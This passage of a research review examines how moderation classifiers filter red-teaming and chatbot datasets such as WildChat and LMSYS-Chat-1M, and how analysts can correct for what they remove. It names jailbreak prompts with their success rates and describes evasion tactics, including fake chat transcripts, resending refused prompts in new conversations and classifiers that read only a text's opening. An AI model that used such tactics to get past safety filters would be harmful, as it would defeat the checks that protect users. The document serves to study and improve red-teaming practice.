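Toyer and colleagues took the cursing in Tensor Trust as a sign of frustration. LMSYS-Chat-1M can partly test this because it preserves the order of messages. Jailbreak commands, demands and manipulation appeared in 1.14% of first messages, fell to 0.53% of second messages, and rose again to 0.74% by the twelfth. Profanity, insults, threats and hate rose from 0.84% of first messages to 1.25% of twelfth messages. They also rose within conversations that had at least twelve user messages, so the increase isn't simply due to hostile people staying longer. This pattern is consistent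 with people opening with a prepared jailbreak and swearing when the conversation goes badly.

The rise in insults is weaker evidence than it looks, because profanity makes up most of the second group and only about one profanity match in nine was aimed at the model. Long conversations may contain more fiction and role-play in which characters swear.

After the assistant apologised, the endpoint flagged 1.73% of the next user messages for harassment or hate, compared with 0.64% after other answers. The rate was similarly higher after refusals. This fits Toyer and colleagues' explanation, but it also fits an attacker who tries an offensive approach after a polite one has failed. The data are observational, and someone would have to read the messages to tell venting from a second attack.

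### Harmless text that gets flagged

The 11.5% for profanity also shows that word lists can be unreliable. The wrong matches that the judge had to look out for were mostly pasted or quoted text, stories, role-play, code, and requests to translate or classify something. A project that deleted every match would mostly have deleted messages like these. Tensor Trust's final word search may have made fewer such mistakes because its attacks were short, with little room for pasted stories, and because the team read the matches.

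Classifiers that score whole texts have related problems with identity terms and dialect. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited five commercial moderation services and found that they relied heavily on group names. They tended to flag neutral descriptions containing words such as "Jews", "Gays" or "Muslims", as well as dialects, replies that argued against hate, and reclaimed slurs. The services also missed hate expressed in coded language, particularly against LGBTQIA+ people and people with disabilities.

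Newer systems have not solved this. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language models and moderation systems, along with the now deprecated Perspective API, on 300 social media posts containing one of three slurs. At least five people from the relevant community had judged whether each post used the slur in a reclaimed or derogatory sense. No system reliably agreed with them, and all did worst on language reclaimed in Black communities. When the prompt explained the difference between reclaimed and derogatory use, the models' justifications changed more than their decisions. The results for OpenAI's moderation model need some care, because Chance and Chang say it wrote out its reasons, but the endpoint returns only scores and flags.

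A classifier can also flag posts wrongly when its definitions differ from the study's. In *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome*, only 17% of the Reddit posts that omni-moderation flagged were toxic by the study's definition, compared with 41% of the flagged Weibo posts. The study used the overall flag, which also covers sexual and violent content, so posts about a romance or a death in the plot could have triggered it.

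In a red-teaming project, participants who write in African American English, or who test how a model treats their own group, would probably get more wrong flags than those who write standard English about passwords. Bans based on the number of flags would then exclude more of these participants. This could change which harms the project finds, since Rastogi and colleagues' results suggest that this depends partly on who takes part.

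### What deletion would have removed

If Zheng and colleagues had deleted every flagged conversation, they would have lost 5.4% of the dataset. Nearly two-thirds of the deleted conversations would have involved sexual content. They would have lost at least 23% of Vicuna-33B's conversations but only about 3% of Llama-2-13B-chat's.

If the endpoint's 10.5% on ToxicChat is a fair guide, it would have left most jailbreak prompts unflagged. But deleting whole conversations removes more than the flagged messages. A user might open with an inoffensive jailbreak, get a refusal, and swear at the model ten messages later. Deleting the conversation for the swearing would also delete the jailbreak and the refusal.

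Successful attacks are especially likely to be deleted because they produce harmful answers, which the classifier may flag. Suppose 40 of 100 politely worded jailbreaks succeed, and the classifier flags none of the prompts but 25 of the 40 harmful answers. Deleting the flagged conversations leaves 75, of which 15 are successes. The success rate in the published data would be 20% instead of 40%, making the model look more resistant than it was.

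Many jailbreak messages repeated the same wording, which would have limited the loss of distinct attack texts. Zeng and colleagues' jailbreak patterns matched 6,403 messages but only 2,199 different texts, and one template accounts for 191 of the matches. A popular template removed from one conversation would probably survive in another, but a jailbreak that only one person wrote could be lost entirely.

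Even when a dataset keeps the flagged text, the classifier still shapes later datasets, because other researchers use its flags to choose what to study. Choi and colleagues took some of their training prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and used OpenAI's moderation labels to divide them into harmful and harmless pools. A jailbreak that the moderation endpoint missed would have gone into the harmless pool. Three language models then relabelled the data, and the team discarded samples whose new label contradicted the original. If this check also covered the chat prompts, it would have removed exactly those missed jailbreaks that the language models recognised.

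## WildChat: an open release without the flagged conversations

Zheng and colleagues left the flagged conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. WildChat, a similar collection of chats with OpenAI's models, comes in two versions. Anyone can download the version without the flagged conversations, but people have to apply for the full one. Researchers can compare the two to work out what the filter removed, which they can't do for Tensor Trust.

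### Free access in exchange for the conversations

The WildChat team put two free chatbots on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets. One ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other on GPT-4. Ai2, the research institute that hosts the project's website, says visitors did not need an account and dates the first million conversations to between April 2023 and April 2024. A later release runs to July 2025 and mostly contains chats with newer models.

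Visitors had to consent twice before they could chat. In the second pop-up, they agreed "that my data may be published or shared" (quoted in Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026, *AI Fiction in the Wild*). The records contain no account names, only a scrambled version of the IP address and an approximate location. Automatic tools removed personal details from the text but missed some, and the creators removed more after other researchers found them.

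Nobody asked WildChat's visitors to attack the model, but some did, and the set-up may have encouraged them. Ai2 warns that anonymity could lead people to have conversations they would avoid on a site that requires registration, and Gupta and colleagues suggest that some visitors came specifically to test the model's limits with prohibited content. Visitors also did not risk losing an account, as people do when they try a jailbreak from a personal OpenAI account. Jailbreaks are therefore probably more common in WildChat than in ordinary ChatGPT use.

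### Two classifiers that often disagree

The creators ran every message through two classifiers. One was OpenAI's moderation endpoint. The other was Detoxify, an open-source model that scores text for qualities such as obscenity, threats and insults, and whose developers trained it on online comments. Their 2024 paper gives these shares of flagged messages:

| Flagged by | User messages | Chatbot answers |
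|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 8.12% | 3.91% |
| OpenAI's endpoint | 6.05% | 5.18% |
| Either | 10.46% | 6.58% |
| Both | 3.73% | 2.50% |

Both classifiers flagged only about a third of the user messages that at least one of them flagged. The creators read examples that only one classifier had flagged and found that most were toxic. The disagreement therefore came mainly from each classifier missing toxic messages that the other caught, so counting a flag from either one improves recall. It also flags 73% more user messages than OpenAI's endpoint alone.

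*ShareChat* (2025), a collection of conversations from five other chatbot platforms, shows the same split. Detoxify flagged more user messages than OpenAI's endpoint on four of the five platforms, while the endpoint flagged more answers on four of the five. This may be because Detoxify was trained on online comments, and a user's crude message looks more like a comment than a chatbot's polished erotic story does.

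Sexual content accounts for 88.51% of the user messages in WildChat that OpenAI's endpoint flagged. Much of it is fiction. Gupta and colleagues used a language model to identify requests for fiction among the 573,453 English conversations in the first release. The two classifiers had flagged 35% of the fiction conversations and about 7% of the rest. The flagged fiction works out to 71% of all flagged English conversations. Deleting the flagged conversations reduces fiction's share of the English data from 34% to 27%.

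### One flagged message removes the whole conversation

WildChat labels a conversation as toxic if either classifier flags any turn in it, whether the user's or the chatbot's. The open release leaves out every such conversation. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, describe the same rule and give the sizes of the open versions:

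| | Full version | Open version | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat-1M | 1,039,785 | 837,989 | 201,796 | 19% |
| WildChat-4.8M | 4,743,336 | 3,199,860 | 1,543,476 | 33% |

A single flagged message removes the whole conversation, so the share of conversations removed is higher than the share of messages flagged. If each exchange independently had a 10% chance of being flagged, the filter would remove 10% of conversations with one exchange and 65% of those with ten. Real flags cluster in the same conversations, so the actual difference is smaller, but an attack that takes many turns still has more chances to be deleted than one that takes a single message.

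It isn't clear why the filter removed a much larger share of the later release. A few heavy users could have had a large effect, since 2% of the users who requested fiction in the first release account for more than 80% of its fiction conversations. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's chatbot use changes over time, found huge spikes in daily traffic late in the collection period, and its main analysis leaves out everything from September 2024 onwards. If the creators scored the later conversations with OpenAI's newer moderation model, its illicit categories would have added flags.

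The open version of WildChat-4.8M has a licence that lets anyone reuse it if they give credit. To get the full version, people have to explain why they need the toxic conversations and wait for approval.

The filter misses some of what it was meant to remove. Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026), in *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, studied how people revise requests for stories and found that many prompts in the supposedly non-toxic part of WildChat were erotic or otherwise toxic.

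### Seven jailbreaks without their successes

WildChat's creators searched the first release for seven jailbreak prompts that people had shared online. They counted an attempt as successful if either classifier flagged the chatbot's answer. The last two columns multiply the number of uses by the success rate:

| Prompt | Uses | Success rate | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 3,903 | 61.82% | 2,413 | 1,490 |
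| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 15.83% | 370 | 1,967 |
| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 68.34% | 1,151 | 533 |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 65.91% | 582 | 301 |
| 4chan user | 408 | 60.78% | 248 | 160 |
| Alphabreak | 356 | 38.42% | 137 | 219 |
| JailMommy | 274 | 71.16% | 195 | 79 |

The seven prompts appear 9,845 times, with about 5,100 successes. The test for success and the rule for removal use the same two classifiers, so a flagged answer counts as a success and also gets its conversation removed. The open release therefore contains none of these successes, and measuring success the same way on that data would give a rate of 0% for all seven prompts.

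At most about 4,750 uses remain, and the real number is probably much lower. A failed attack stays only if neither classifier flagged the prompt or anything else in the conversation, and several of these prompts seem, from their names, to ask for erotica. Even at the maximum, the prompts' relative shares would be misleading. Narotica is the most common of the seven in the full data, but Do Anything Now would be the most common in the open data, rising from 24% of uses to 41% because it had the lowest success rate.

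These are failures only by the classifiers' standard, and the classifiers can miss a harmful answer written in a calm tone, as in LMSYS-Chat-1M. This may partly explain the low rate for Do Anything Now, a general-purpose jailbreak that people could use to ask for many things that don't produce offensive language, whereas a working erotica prompt produces the kind of text the classifiers detect best. Some successful attacks may therefore remain in the open data, but someone would have to read the answers to find them.

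### Research that needs the removed conversations

In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) asked whether jailbreaks are more complex than ordinary conversations. They combined six datasets into about 2.2 million conversations, of which 990,372 came from WildChat, more than the open version of the first release contains. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user's and the chatbot's text were toxic, and as an unsuccessful one if only the user's was. If they had used the open release, WildChat would have added almost nothing to either group.

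Creo and colleagues compared successful jailbreaks, unsuccessful ones and normal conversations on 12 measures, including length, vocabulary and how predictable the text was. Only 3 of the 36 comparisons showed even a small difference. For example, successful jailbreaks were somewhat longer than normal conversations. They conclude that ordinary users' jailbreaks have a practical limit on their complexity. But their definition counts a plain request for erotica as a jailbreak and a polite jailbreak as a normal conversation, which would make the groups look more alike than they are.

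Their finding about changes over time relies less on that distinction. In WildChat, the toxicity of users' messages stayed about the same, while the toxicity of the answers fell in June 2023 and mostly stayed lower. Creo and colleagues attribute the fall to updates to OpenAI's models. In the open release, both toxicity levels would be close to zero throughout, so the fall would not be visible.

Deshmukh and colleagues used the full version of WildChat-4.8M to track how people revised their story requests. The model refused about 23% of explicit prompts and 1.9% of the others. When it refused a sensitive prompt, users sent the same text again within two hours 17% of the time, compared with 8% when it didn't refuse. For the average user, about 36% of repeated prompts got past the refusal. Among people who tried both methods, repeating the prompt in a new conversation worked 28% of the time,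 while repeating it in the same conversation worked only 7% of the time.

The open release could make such a sequence look like a failure when it succeeded. Suppose someone sends a suggestive prompt, which neither classifier flags, and the model refuses. They paste it into a new conversation and get an explicit story, which a classifier does flag. The open release keeps the first conversation and omits the second, so the person appears to have given up.

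Deshmukh and colleagues also found that 83.1% of the first jailbreak prompts in these chains of revisions came at the start, rather than after a refusal. The language model that labelled the prompts made a fair number of mistakes, but the result is consistent with LMSYS-Chat-1M, where jailbreak commands were most common in first messages.

### Studies that start from the reduced data

Many researchers use the open version for purposes unrelated to attacks. Suh and colleagues used it to train a user simulator, a language model that writes the next message a person might send to a chatbot. They then trained assistants through conversations with different simulators. In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the WildChat simulator won 58% of comparisons with the original assistant, while one trained with an ordinary language model playing a user won 51%. Suh and colleagues argue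 that real people are less predictable than a model playing a user, partly because they phrase things confusingly and express frustration.

The open data omits many of the users who expressed their frustration most crudely, so a simulator trained on it is probably politer than WildChat's actual users. An assistant trained with this simulator will encounter little abuse and few explicit jailbreaks. This matters little for editing or creative writing, which are closer to what Suh and colleagues tested, but it would make the simulator a poor substitute for real users in a safety test.

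Later cleaning can remove attacks that got through the first filter. To remove copied-and-pasted text, Suh and colleagues deleted any conversation whose opening message contained a seven-word sequence that appeared more than 100 times in the data. This reduced the number of English WildChat-4.8M conversations from about 1.02 million to 248,000. Popular jailbreaks are also copied and pasted, so this step can remove them too.

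*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) also began with the non-toxic part of WildChat-4.8M, then removed repeated templates and conversations containing words on a list of toxic strings. It also removed openings with the speaker labels of a chat transcript, because many people had used this format to get around the chatbot's restrictions. Some jailbreaks use invented transcripts in which the model appears to have already agreed to a request. A filter for this format can remove an attack strategy even when the text contains nothing offensive. To exclude a single prolific user, the study deleted every conversation that mentioned any of four characters from one video game.

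*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) describes WildChat as unfiltered and gives the size of the full version, but it starts with 478,498 English conversations. Gupta and colleagues' figures leave 478,583 English conversations after the flagged ones are removed, so Potts and Sudhof almost certainly started from the open version. They then excluded conversations tagged as adversarial or explicit, as well as those in which the model refused immediately. The open version already lacked jailbreaks with flagged answers, and excluding immediate refusals would have removed many of the failed jailbreaks.

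These exclusions make sense for a study of ordinary use, but they could affect the main result. Potts and Sudhof found that 79% of the chatbot's failures were invisible, meaning the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Swearing at the chatbot after a bad answer is an overt sign, and either classifier might flag it, so the open release could contain too few visible failures. The effect is probably small, because most of the flagged text is sexual, but nobody can measure it from the open data alone.

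### When a moderation tool chooses the attacks

Some red-teaming researchers do the opposite and keep only the text that a classifier flags. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets. One used OpenAI's moderation endpoint to find adversarial prompts in existing conversations, then kept those whose answers Llama Guard classified as harmful. Another used a classifier from earlier research on offensive dialogue and called the result an "inherited definition of toxicity".

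This method lets researchers search far more text than they could read, but it finds only attacks that the tools detect. On ToxicChat, the 2023 version of OpenAI's endpoint caught about one jailbreak in ten. If one team publishes only unflagged conversations and another searches for attacks only among flagged ones, a polite jailbreak ends up in the first team's data as an ordinary conversation, and neither team studies it as an attack.

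Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that their interviewees rarely questioned definitions of harm once those definitions were built into a dataset or tool. One exception was a researcher who removed 100 copyright prompts from a well-known benchmark because he disagreed with their labels. Fifteen of the 22 interviewees were PhD students and all 22 had a background in computer science, so the interviews show that people choose data this way but not how common it is across the field.

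### The case for the open version

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* mainly studied conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, which its researchers were not allowed to publish. They repeated the analysis on the open version of WildChat, so anyone can download the same data and rerun that part of the study. If they had used the full version, readers would have had to apply for access first.

The open version also spares researchers and annotators some disturbing text, but not all of it. Deshmukh and colleagues, who deliberately applied no extra toxicity filter, held repeated discussions among their annotators about the material. They warn that anyone who works with WildChat's story prompts will come across explicit content.

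Filtered data is also safer to send to commercial models, which researchers often use to label conversations. One person Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed said that OpenAI had cut off their lab's access because its red-teaming study involved generating and evaluating harmful content. A student who only wants to count requests for spreadsheet help has no reason to risk losing access.

Privacy may be the strongest reason to restrict the flagged conversations. Most of them are sexual, and some of WildChat's text still contained personal details after automatic cleaning. Gupta and colleagues also doubt that every visitor read or fully understood the consent notice. A leftover name that might do little harm in a request for a cover letter could seriously embarrass someone in an erotic story.

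## How to measure and reduce what a filter removes

Statisticians treat removed text as missing data. If poorer households answer a survey less often than others, analysts give extra weight to the poorer households that did answer. The same correction can work for attacks if the organisers know how likely each kind was to stay in the data and some of each kind remained.

### Weighting by the chance of staying in the data

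In inverse-probability weighting, each record counts as 1 divided by its chance of staying in the data. An attack that had a 50% chance of staying counts as two attacks, itself and one that the filter removed.

Suppose a contest collects 100,000 attacks, of which 4% use a profane style. The classifier flags 60% of the profane attacks and 1% of the rest:

| | Profane style | Other attacks | Total | Profane share |
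|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 4,000 | 96,000 | 100,000 | 4.0% |
| Flagged | 2,400 | 960 | 3,360 | 71% |
| Left after deletion | 1,600 | 95,040 | 96,640 | 1.7% |

Deleting the flagged attacks cuts the profane share from 4% to about 1.7%, but the contest's overall success rate might hardly change. If 30% of profane attacks and 10% of the others succeed, the overall rate falls from 10.8% to 10.3%. Readers who saw only this average could not tell that most of the profane attacks had been removed.

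Suppose the organisers save all 3,360 flagged attacks and read 500 of them, chosen at random. Each one they read then represents 6.72 flagged attacks (3,360 / 500). About 357 of the 500 should be profane, which implies about 2,400 profane attacks among those flagged (357 × 6.72). Adding the 1,600 unflagged profane attacks gives about 4,000, or 4% of all submissions. With a sample of this size, the estimate would normally fall between 3.9% and 4.1%.

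This assumes that the organisers know how many unflagged attacks are profane, which is harder to find out because such attacks are rare. A random sample of 500 unflagged attacks would contain only about eight, so the estimate for the whole contest could range from about 3% to 5.5%. Reading 5,000 would narrow the range to roughly 3.6% to 4.4%. Organisers should therefore read mostly text that the classifier passed, although they may be more inclined to check what it flagged.

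Reading only the 500 highest-scoring attacks would give the wrong answer. If 490 of them are profane and the organisers apply that 98% to all 3,360 flagged attacks, they get 3,293 profane ones, and their estimate for the contest rises to 4.9%. They would also overrate the classifier's precision, because false alarms tend to have lower scores, and they would probably miss any polite attack that it flagged by mistake. Weighting cannot correct this, because the lower-scoring texts had no chance of selection. Reviewers who want to find serious threats quickly can read every text that scores above 0.9 and a random tenth of the other flagged texts, then give the two groups weights of 1 and 10.

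A reader who has only the published data can also use weights, but needs to know the filter's error rates. In the example, profane attacks had a 40% chance of staying in the data and others had a 99% chance, so the weights are 2.5 and about 1.01. These weights recover the right totals, but they assume that the remaining profane attacks are typical of the deleted ones. The remaining attacks are probably milder, since the classifier let them through. Reviewing a random sample of the flagged text avoids this assumption.

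### How OpenAI reweighted filtered images

In 2022, OpenAI used a similar correction after removing violent and sexual images from the training data for its image generator DALL·E 2, as it describes in *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*. For the prompt "a ceo", a model trained on the unfiltered images drew more men than women, while one trained on the filtered images drew almost only men.

OpenAI measured the filter's effect by counting words in the images' captions. Filtering reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% but of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suspected that the original images showed women in sexual contexts more often than men, and that its classifiers might also be biased.

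OpenAI explains the correction with the example of a collection with equal numbers of cat and dog photos. A filter removes half the cats and three-quarters of the dogs, leaving two cats for every dog. Counting each remaining dog twice restores the balance.

With real images, nobody had a list of everything the filter had affected. OpenAI therefore trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, and calculated each image's weight from its answer:

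weight = P(unfiltered | image) ÷ P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered collection, the image's weight is 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4. In the pet example, a dog photo gets a weight of 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 and a cat photo about 0.75, so each dog photo again counts twice as much as each cat photo.

OpenAI kept this classifier simple so that it would not learn the filter's exact rule. A classifier that learned the rule would identify every removed image and give all the surviving ones the same weight, so reweighting would have no effect. A simpler model detects broad categories that the filter has made rarer, such as pictures of women. After reweighting, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were within about 1% of their original values.

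A red-teaming project could train the same kind of classifier on its complete log and its public release, then publish a weight with each released attack. Readers could use the weights to estimate how common each strategy was before filtering, without seeing the deleted text. But weighting only changes how much each surviving attack counts, so it cannot recover the variety of the original attacks.

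Removing less data in the first place works better. OpenAI estimated that its DALL·E 2 filters had removed about 5% of the dataset, and that most of those images were acceptable. It later made the filters less selective for DALL·E 3. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, this change gave it more training data and reduced the bias against generating women.

### What weighting cannot recover

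Weighting the surviving attacks can't show how common a style was if the filter deletes every attack in that style, and the estimate is unreliable if the filter deletes nearly all of them. If each attack has a 1% chance of surviving, each survivor counts as 100 attacks, so finding three survivors instead of two raises the estimate from 200 to 300. Organisers can avoid this problem by saving the deleted text and reviewing a sample of it.

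Saving text doesn't help with bans, because the banned player never writes the later attacks. Suppose the organisers ban somebody who made 40 attacks in the first ten days of a thirty-day contest. At the same pace, the player would have made another 80, but nobody can know what they would have been. The organisers could instead let the player continue and hide the attacks from everyone else. This would protect other players and keep the data, but it would need the model provider's consent.

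Weighting also can't recover attacks that players thought of but didn't write because of the rules.

### Estimating the strategies nobody has seen

A random review can miss rare strategies even when the organisers have saved everything. The Good-Turing estimate gives the approximate chance that the next item reviewed will contain a new strategy. To calculate it, reviewers divide the number of strategies seen exactly once by the number of items reviewed.

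Suppose the organisers read 500 flagged attacks and find ten strategies that each appear exactly once. Ten of the 500 attacks, or 2%, then use a strategy found in none of the other 499. An unread flagged attack should therefore have about a 2% chance of using a strategy that the organisers haven't seen. With 2,860 flagged attacks still unread, about 57 of them should use such a strategy.

Some of these strategies may also occur in the unflagged data, so deleting the flagged attacks would not erase them. To allow for this, the organisers can count only the strategies that appear once in the review and never in the unflagged attacks. If four of the ten qualify, the chance is 0.8%, or about 23 of the unread attacks. The estimate counts attacks, not strategies, so these could use 23 different strategies or repeat one or two.

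The result depends on how finely the reviewers divide strategies. If they treat every fictional character as a separate strategy, they will find many that appear only once. When players copy each other, fewer strategies appear only once, because a new trick that two friends share is counted twice. Counting each strategy only once per player reduces the effect of one person repeating an attack, but not the effect of copying.

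The estimate also applies only to text collected in the same way. If organisers calculate it from a release without flagged attacks, it estimates what they would find by collecting more attacks and filtering them again, so it does not cover attacks that the filter always removes.

### An experiment on the rules

Organisers can measure how much the rules alone limit what players try by randomly assigning players to terms that either forbid or allow offensive language. Both groups would have the same models, prizes and harmless target. The classifier would score everything silently and block nothing, so differences beyond chance would come from the rules. To measure the filter's effect separately, organisers could run a second random split, blocking flagged attacks for one group and letting all attacks through for the other.

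Players in different groups must not see each other's attacks, because they would copy them. The analysis should compare players rather than attacks, so that one prolific person doesn't decide the result. If 10% of players used profane attacks under the permissive rules and 5% did under the strict ones, the organisers would need about 870 players, split evenly between the two groups, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. HackAPrompt, with more than 2,800 competitors, was large enough for this, but LLMail-Inject, with 839 participants, was slightly too small.

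Extra swearing in the permissive group could be venting. To tell whether the strict rules had deprived the project of anything useful, the organisers would also have to compare how many different strategies each group found and how often those strategies worked.

### When the classifier changes

These calculations assume that the classifier stays the same, but companies update their classifiers, sometimes without telling anyone. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of sentence openings for testing whether models produce toxic text. Its creators had scored the openings with Perspective API before September 2020 and counted 21,744 as toxic. In February 2023, Perspective API scored only 11,676 as toxic at the same threshold, 46% fewer. A project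 that ran for several years with a fixed threshold could see its flags fall by nearly half even if people wrote as before.

Rescoring also changed comparisons between models. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the answers of 37 models on HELM, a public benchmark that was only about six months old. Scores on its main toxicity measure changed for 13 models, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd least toxic.

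They advise researchers to publish the date when they scored their data, and benchmark maintainers to rescore a fixed control set whenever they add a model. A red-teaming contest could rescore the same 500 texts every week. If flags on the control set fall from 10% to 6%, the classifier has changed. If they stay at 10% while flags on new attacks fall, the players have probably changed their attacks.

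OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation endpoint and warns that rules based on the model's scores may need recalibration. Developers can avoid silent upgrades by requesting the dated version, which OpenAI's *Moderations* reference page lists next to the "latest" name. But they still depend on OpenAI to keep that version running, and OpenAI has already withdrawn the text-only models.

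Perspective API closes on 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study the service. In 61 of them, researchers used it to evaluate language models, which in red-teaming included flagging potentially offensive inputs. Jigsaw never let users choose a fixed version, so researchers already had trouble repeating old measurements, and after the shutdown nobody will be able to rerun them. Repeating ToxicChat's selection of prompts, for example, would require saved scores, because its team used Perspective to decide which prompts to leave unread.

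Hartmann and colleagues also cite earlier research that found Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its documentation. Many role-play jailbreaks are longer than that. If the profanity or the harmful request comes near the end, the score may be based only on a harmless introduction.

Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets to preserve some evidence of how Perspective scored text. Developers of new classifiers can compare their results with these scores. The archive doesn't show how an earlier version of Perspective would have scored the same texts, so researchers can't use it to recover the flags that a project got in 2023.

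For new projects, Hartmann and colleagues recommend open-weight classifiers with clear version numbers. Anyone can download such a model and repeat the scoring years later. For example, researchers can rerun WildChat's Detoxify scoring even if OpenAI changes or retires its endpoint.

A fixed classifier also keeps making the same mistakes. Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's data, and its developers warn that it tends to score profanity as toxic whatever the writer meant. Guard models let researchers write their own policy in the prompt, but they must also publish the prompt's exact wording. Running these models takes hardware and staff time, and players can download the classifier and practise getting past it. A long-running contest could use an updated service to protect participants and a fixed model to measure changes in the data.

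### Keeping flagged text

Organisers lose the least data if they publish flagged text with a label, as Zheng and colleagues did with LMSYS-Chat-1M. Readers can then apply their own threshold or correct the classifier's mistakes. But everyone who downloads the data also gets the slurs and any personal details that automatic cleaning missed. Some material, such as sexual content involving children, is illegal to publish even with a label.

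Gated release, which WildChat uses for its full version, keeps most of the research value and limits who sees the text. But someone has to review applications for as long as the dataset is in use, and readers without access can't check results based on the restricted part. Researchers in a hurry may also just use the open version.

If the text is too sensitive even for approved applicants to download, the organisers can keep it on a secure server and run outside researchers' analyses there. Gray Swan does something similar when it tests outsiders' models on attacks those outsiders cannot see. An archive like this needs a person in charge, a date for deleting personal data, and funding that continues after the original grant ends. It also leaves outside researchers dependent on an organisation that may lose interest.

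With any of these arrangements, the public file can still include a row for each removed attack, giving its date, scores, strategy and result but not its text. Hartmann and colleagues' archive similarly contains record identifiers and scores without the original texts. In the invented contest, the public file would gain 3,360 rows. Labelling the strategies would take the most effort, because people would have to read the attacks or a language model would have to sort them. Organisers should also avoid exact timestamps if these could help identify a player.

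Using a harmless target, as HackAPrompt did, is the easiest way to reduce what a filter removes in a project that studies how attacks override instructions. A harmless target can't test whether a model will give dangerous advice, and it doesn't stop players from swearing.

### Permission and legal protection

Projects could filter less if they didn't have to worry about losing access to the model. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found that leading AI companies' terms prohibited research into most sensitive flaws. They knew of account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account of an artist who had shown that its image generator had a plagiarism problem.

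According to Longpre and colleagues, uncertainty about such penalties gives researchers a reason to study more benign attacks instead of offensive or dangerous ones. This would affect a dataset before anyone submits an attack, because cautious organisers may choose a milder target or stricter rules than their research requires. The evidence comes from informal discussions the authors had among themselves and with colleagues. They acknowledge that it leaves out people whom the risk deterred entirely, so the effect could be larger than this evidence suggests.

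Longpre and colleagues ask companies to offer researchers a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal one, a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under the technical one, it promises to make reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, and to restore any it wrongly suspended. They also argue that the company should not be the only judge of good faith, since it could use that power against research that embarrasses it.

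Someone still has to distinguish researchers from people who only claim to be. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profits could approve people and take responsibility for any misuse of the access they grant. This would be awkward for a public contest, where a university would have to answer for text from thousands of strangers. Organisers would probably still need a separate agreement with the provider that covers participants and specifies what text they are likely to submit and what happens if it breaks the usual rules. Negotiating that agreement takes time and gives the provider some influence over research on its own product.

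Running an open-weight model on the project's own computers avoids the account problem. Longpre and colleagues give this as a reason Meta's Llama models are popular among red-teamers. However, the results may not apply to the closed models most people use.

OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal, although the exact scope remained unclear. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) then proposed that AI companies set up broad programmes for reporting flaws, with legal protection for people who report them.

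US copyright law has become somewhat clearer. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans getting around technical locks on copyrighted works, and researchers had asked for an exemption for studies of AI trustworthiness. The government refused in October 2024 (IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024), partly because the Copyright Office did not think common methods broke Section 1201. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* lists prompt injection, jailbreak prompts and opening a new account after a ban among these methods. The people who call the ruling a partial win in that article were involved in lobbying for the clarification. They concede that researchers still have no clear safe harbour and that other anti-hacking laws may apply.

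The U.S. Copyright Office is considering another round of exemptions. Its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* page lists 7 December 2026 as the deadline for the first comments on ten groups of proposals. Any exemptions would take effect in 2027 at the earliest.

HackerOne, a company that connects organisations with security researchers, launched a voluntary safe harbour for AI testing in January 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). Organisations that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith research, to waive some of their terms of service, and to support researchers if a third party makes a claim against them. It covers only systems that the organisation owns or controls. A university that adopts it therefore can't protect a contest that runs on a rented model unless the model's provider adopts it too.

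A company's promise also cannot protect anyone from prosecution. Longpre and colleagues note that deliberately getting a model to generate certain content, particularly images and video, is illegal in some places even for research. Organisers of such work would need the government to grant them legal protection, or a target that does not involve the illegal content.

### Protecting the people who review

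Somebody has to read the flagged text that is kept for review. Research on professional moderators links regular exposure to abusive material with distress, burnout and post-traumatic stress disorder. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether softening the text would help. The system hid which group a comment attacked and rewrote offensive phrases in milder language. In the full version, reviewers could click to see the original.

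Eighty people, assigned to four groups, moderated 100 comments for a fictional news site. One group saw the original comments, while the others used different combinations of the system's features. The softened text did not leave people less tired or in a better mood, although many said in interviews that it acted as a buffer. Accuracy stayed between 0.75 and 0.80 in every group, and recall rose slightly in the two groups that saw rewritten phrases. This was a single simulated task, so it can't show whether the system would help someone who reads abuse every day.

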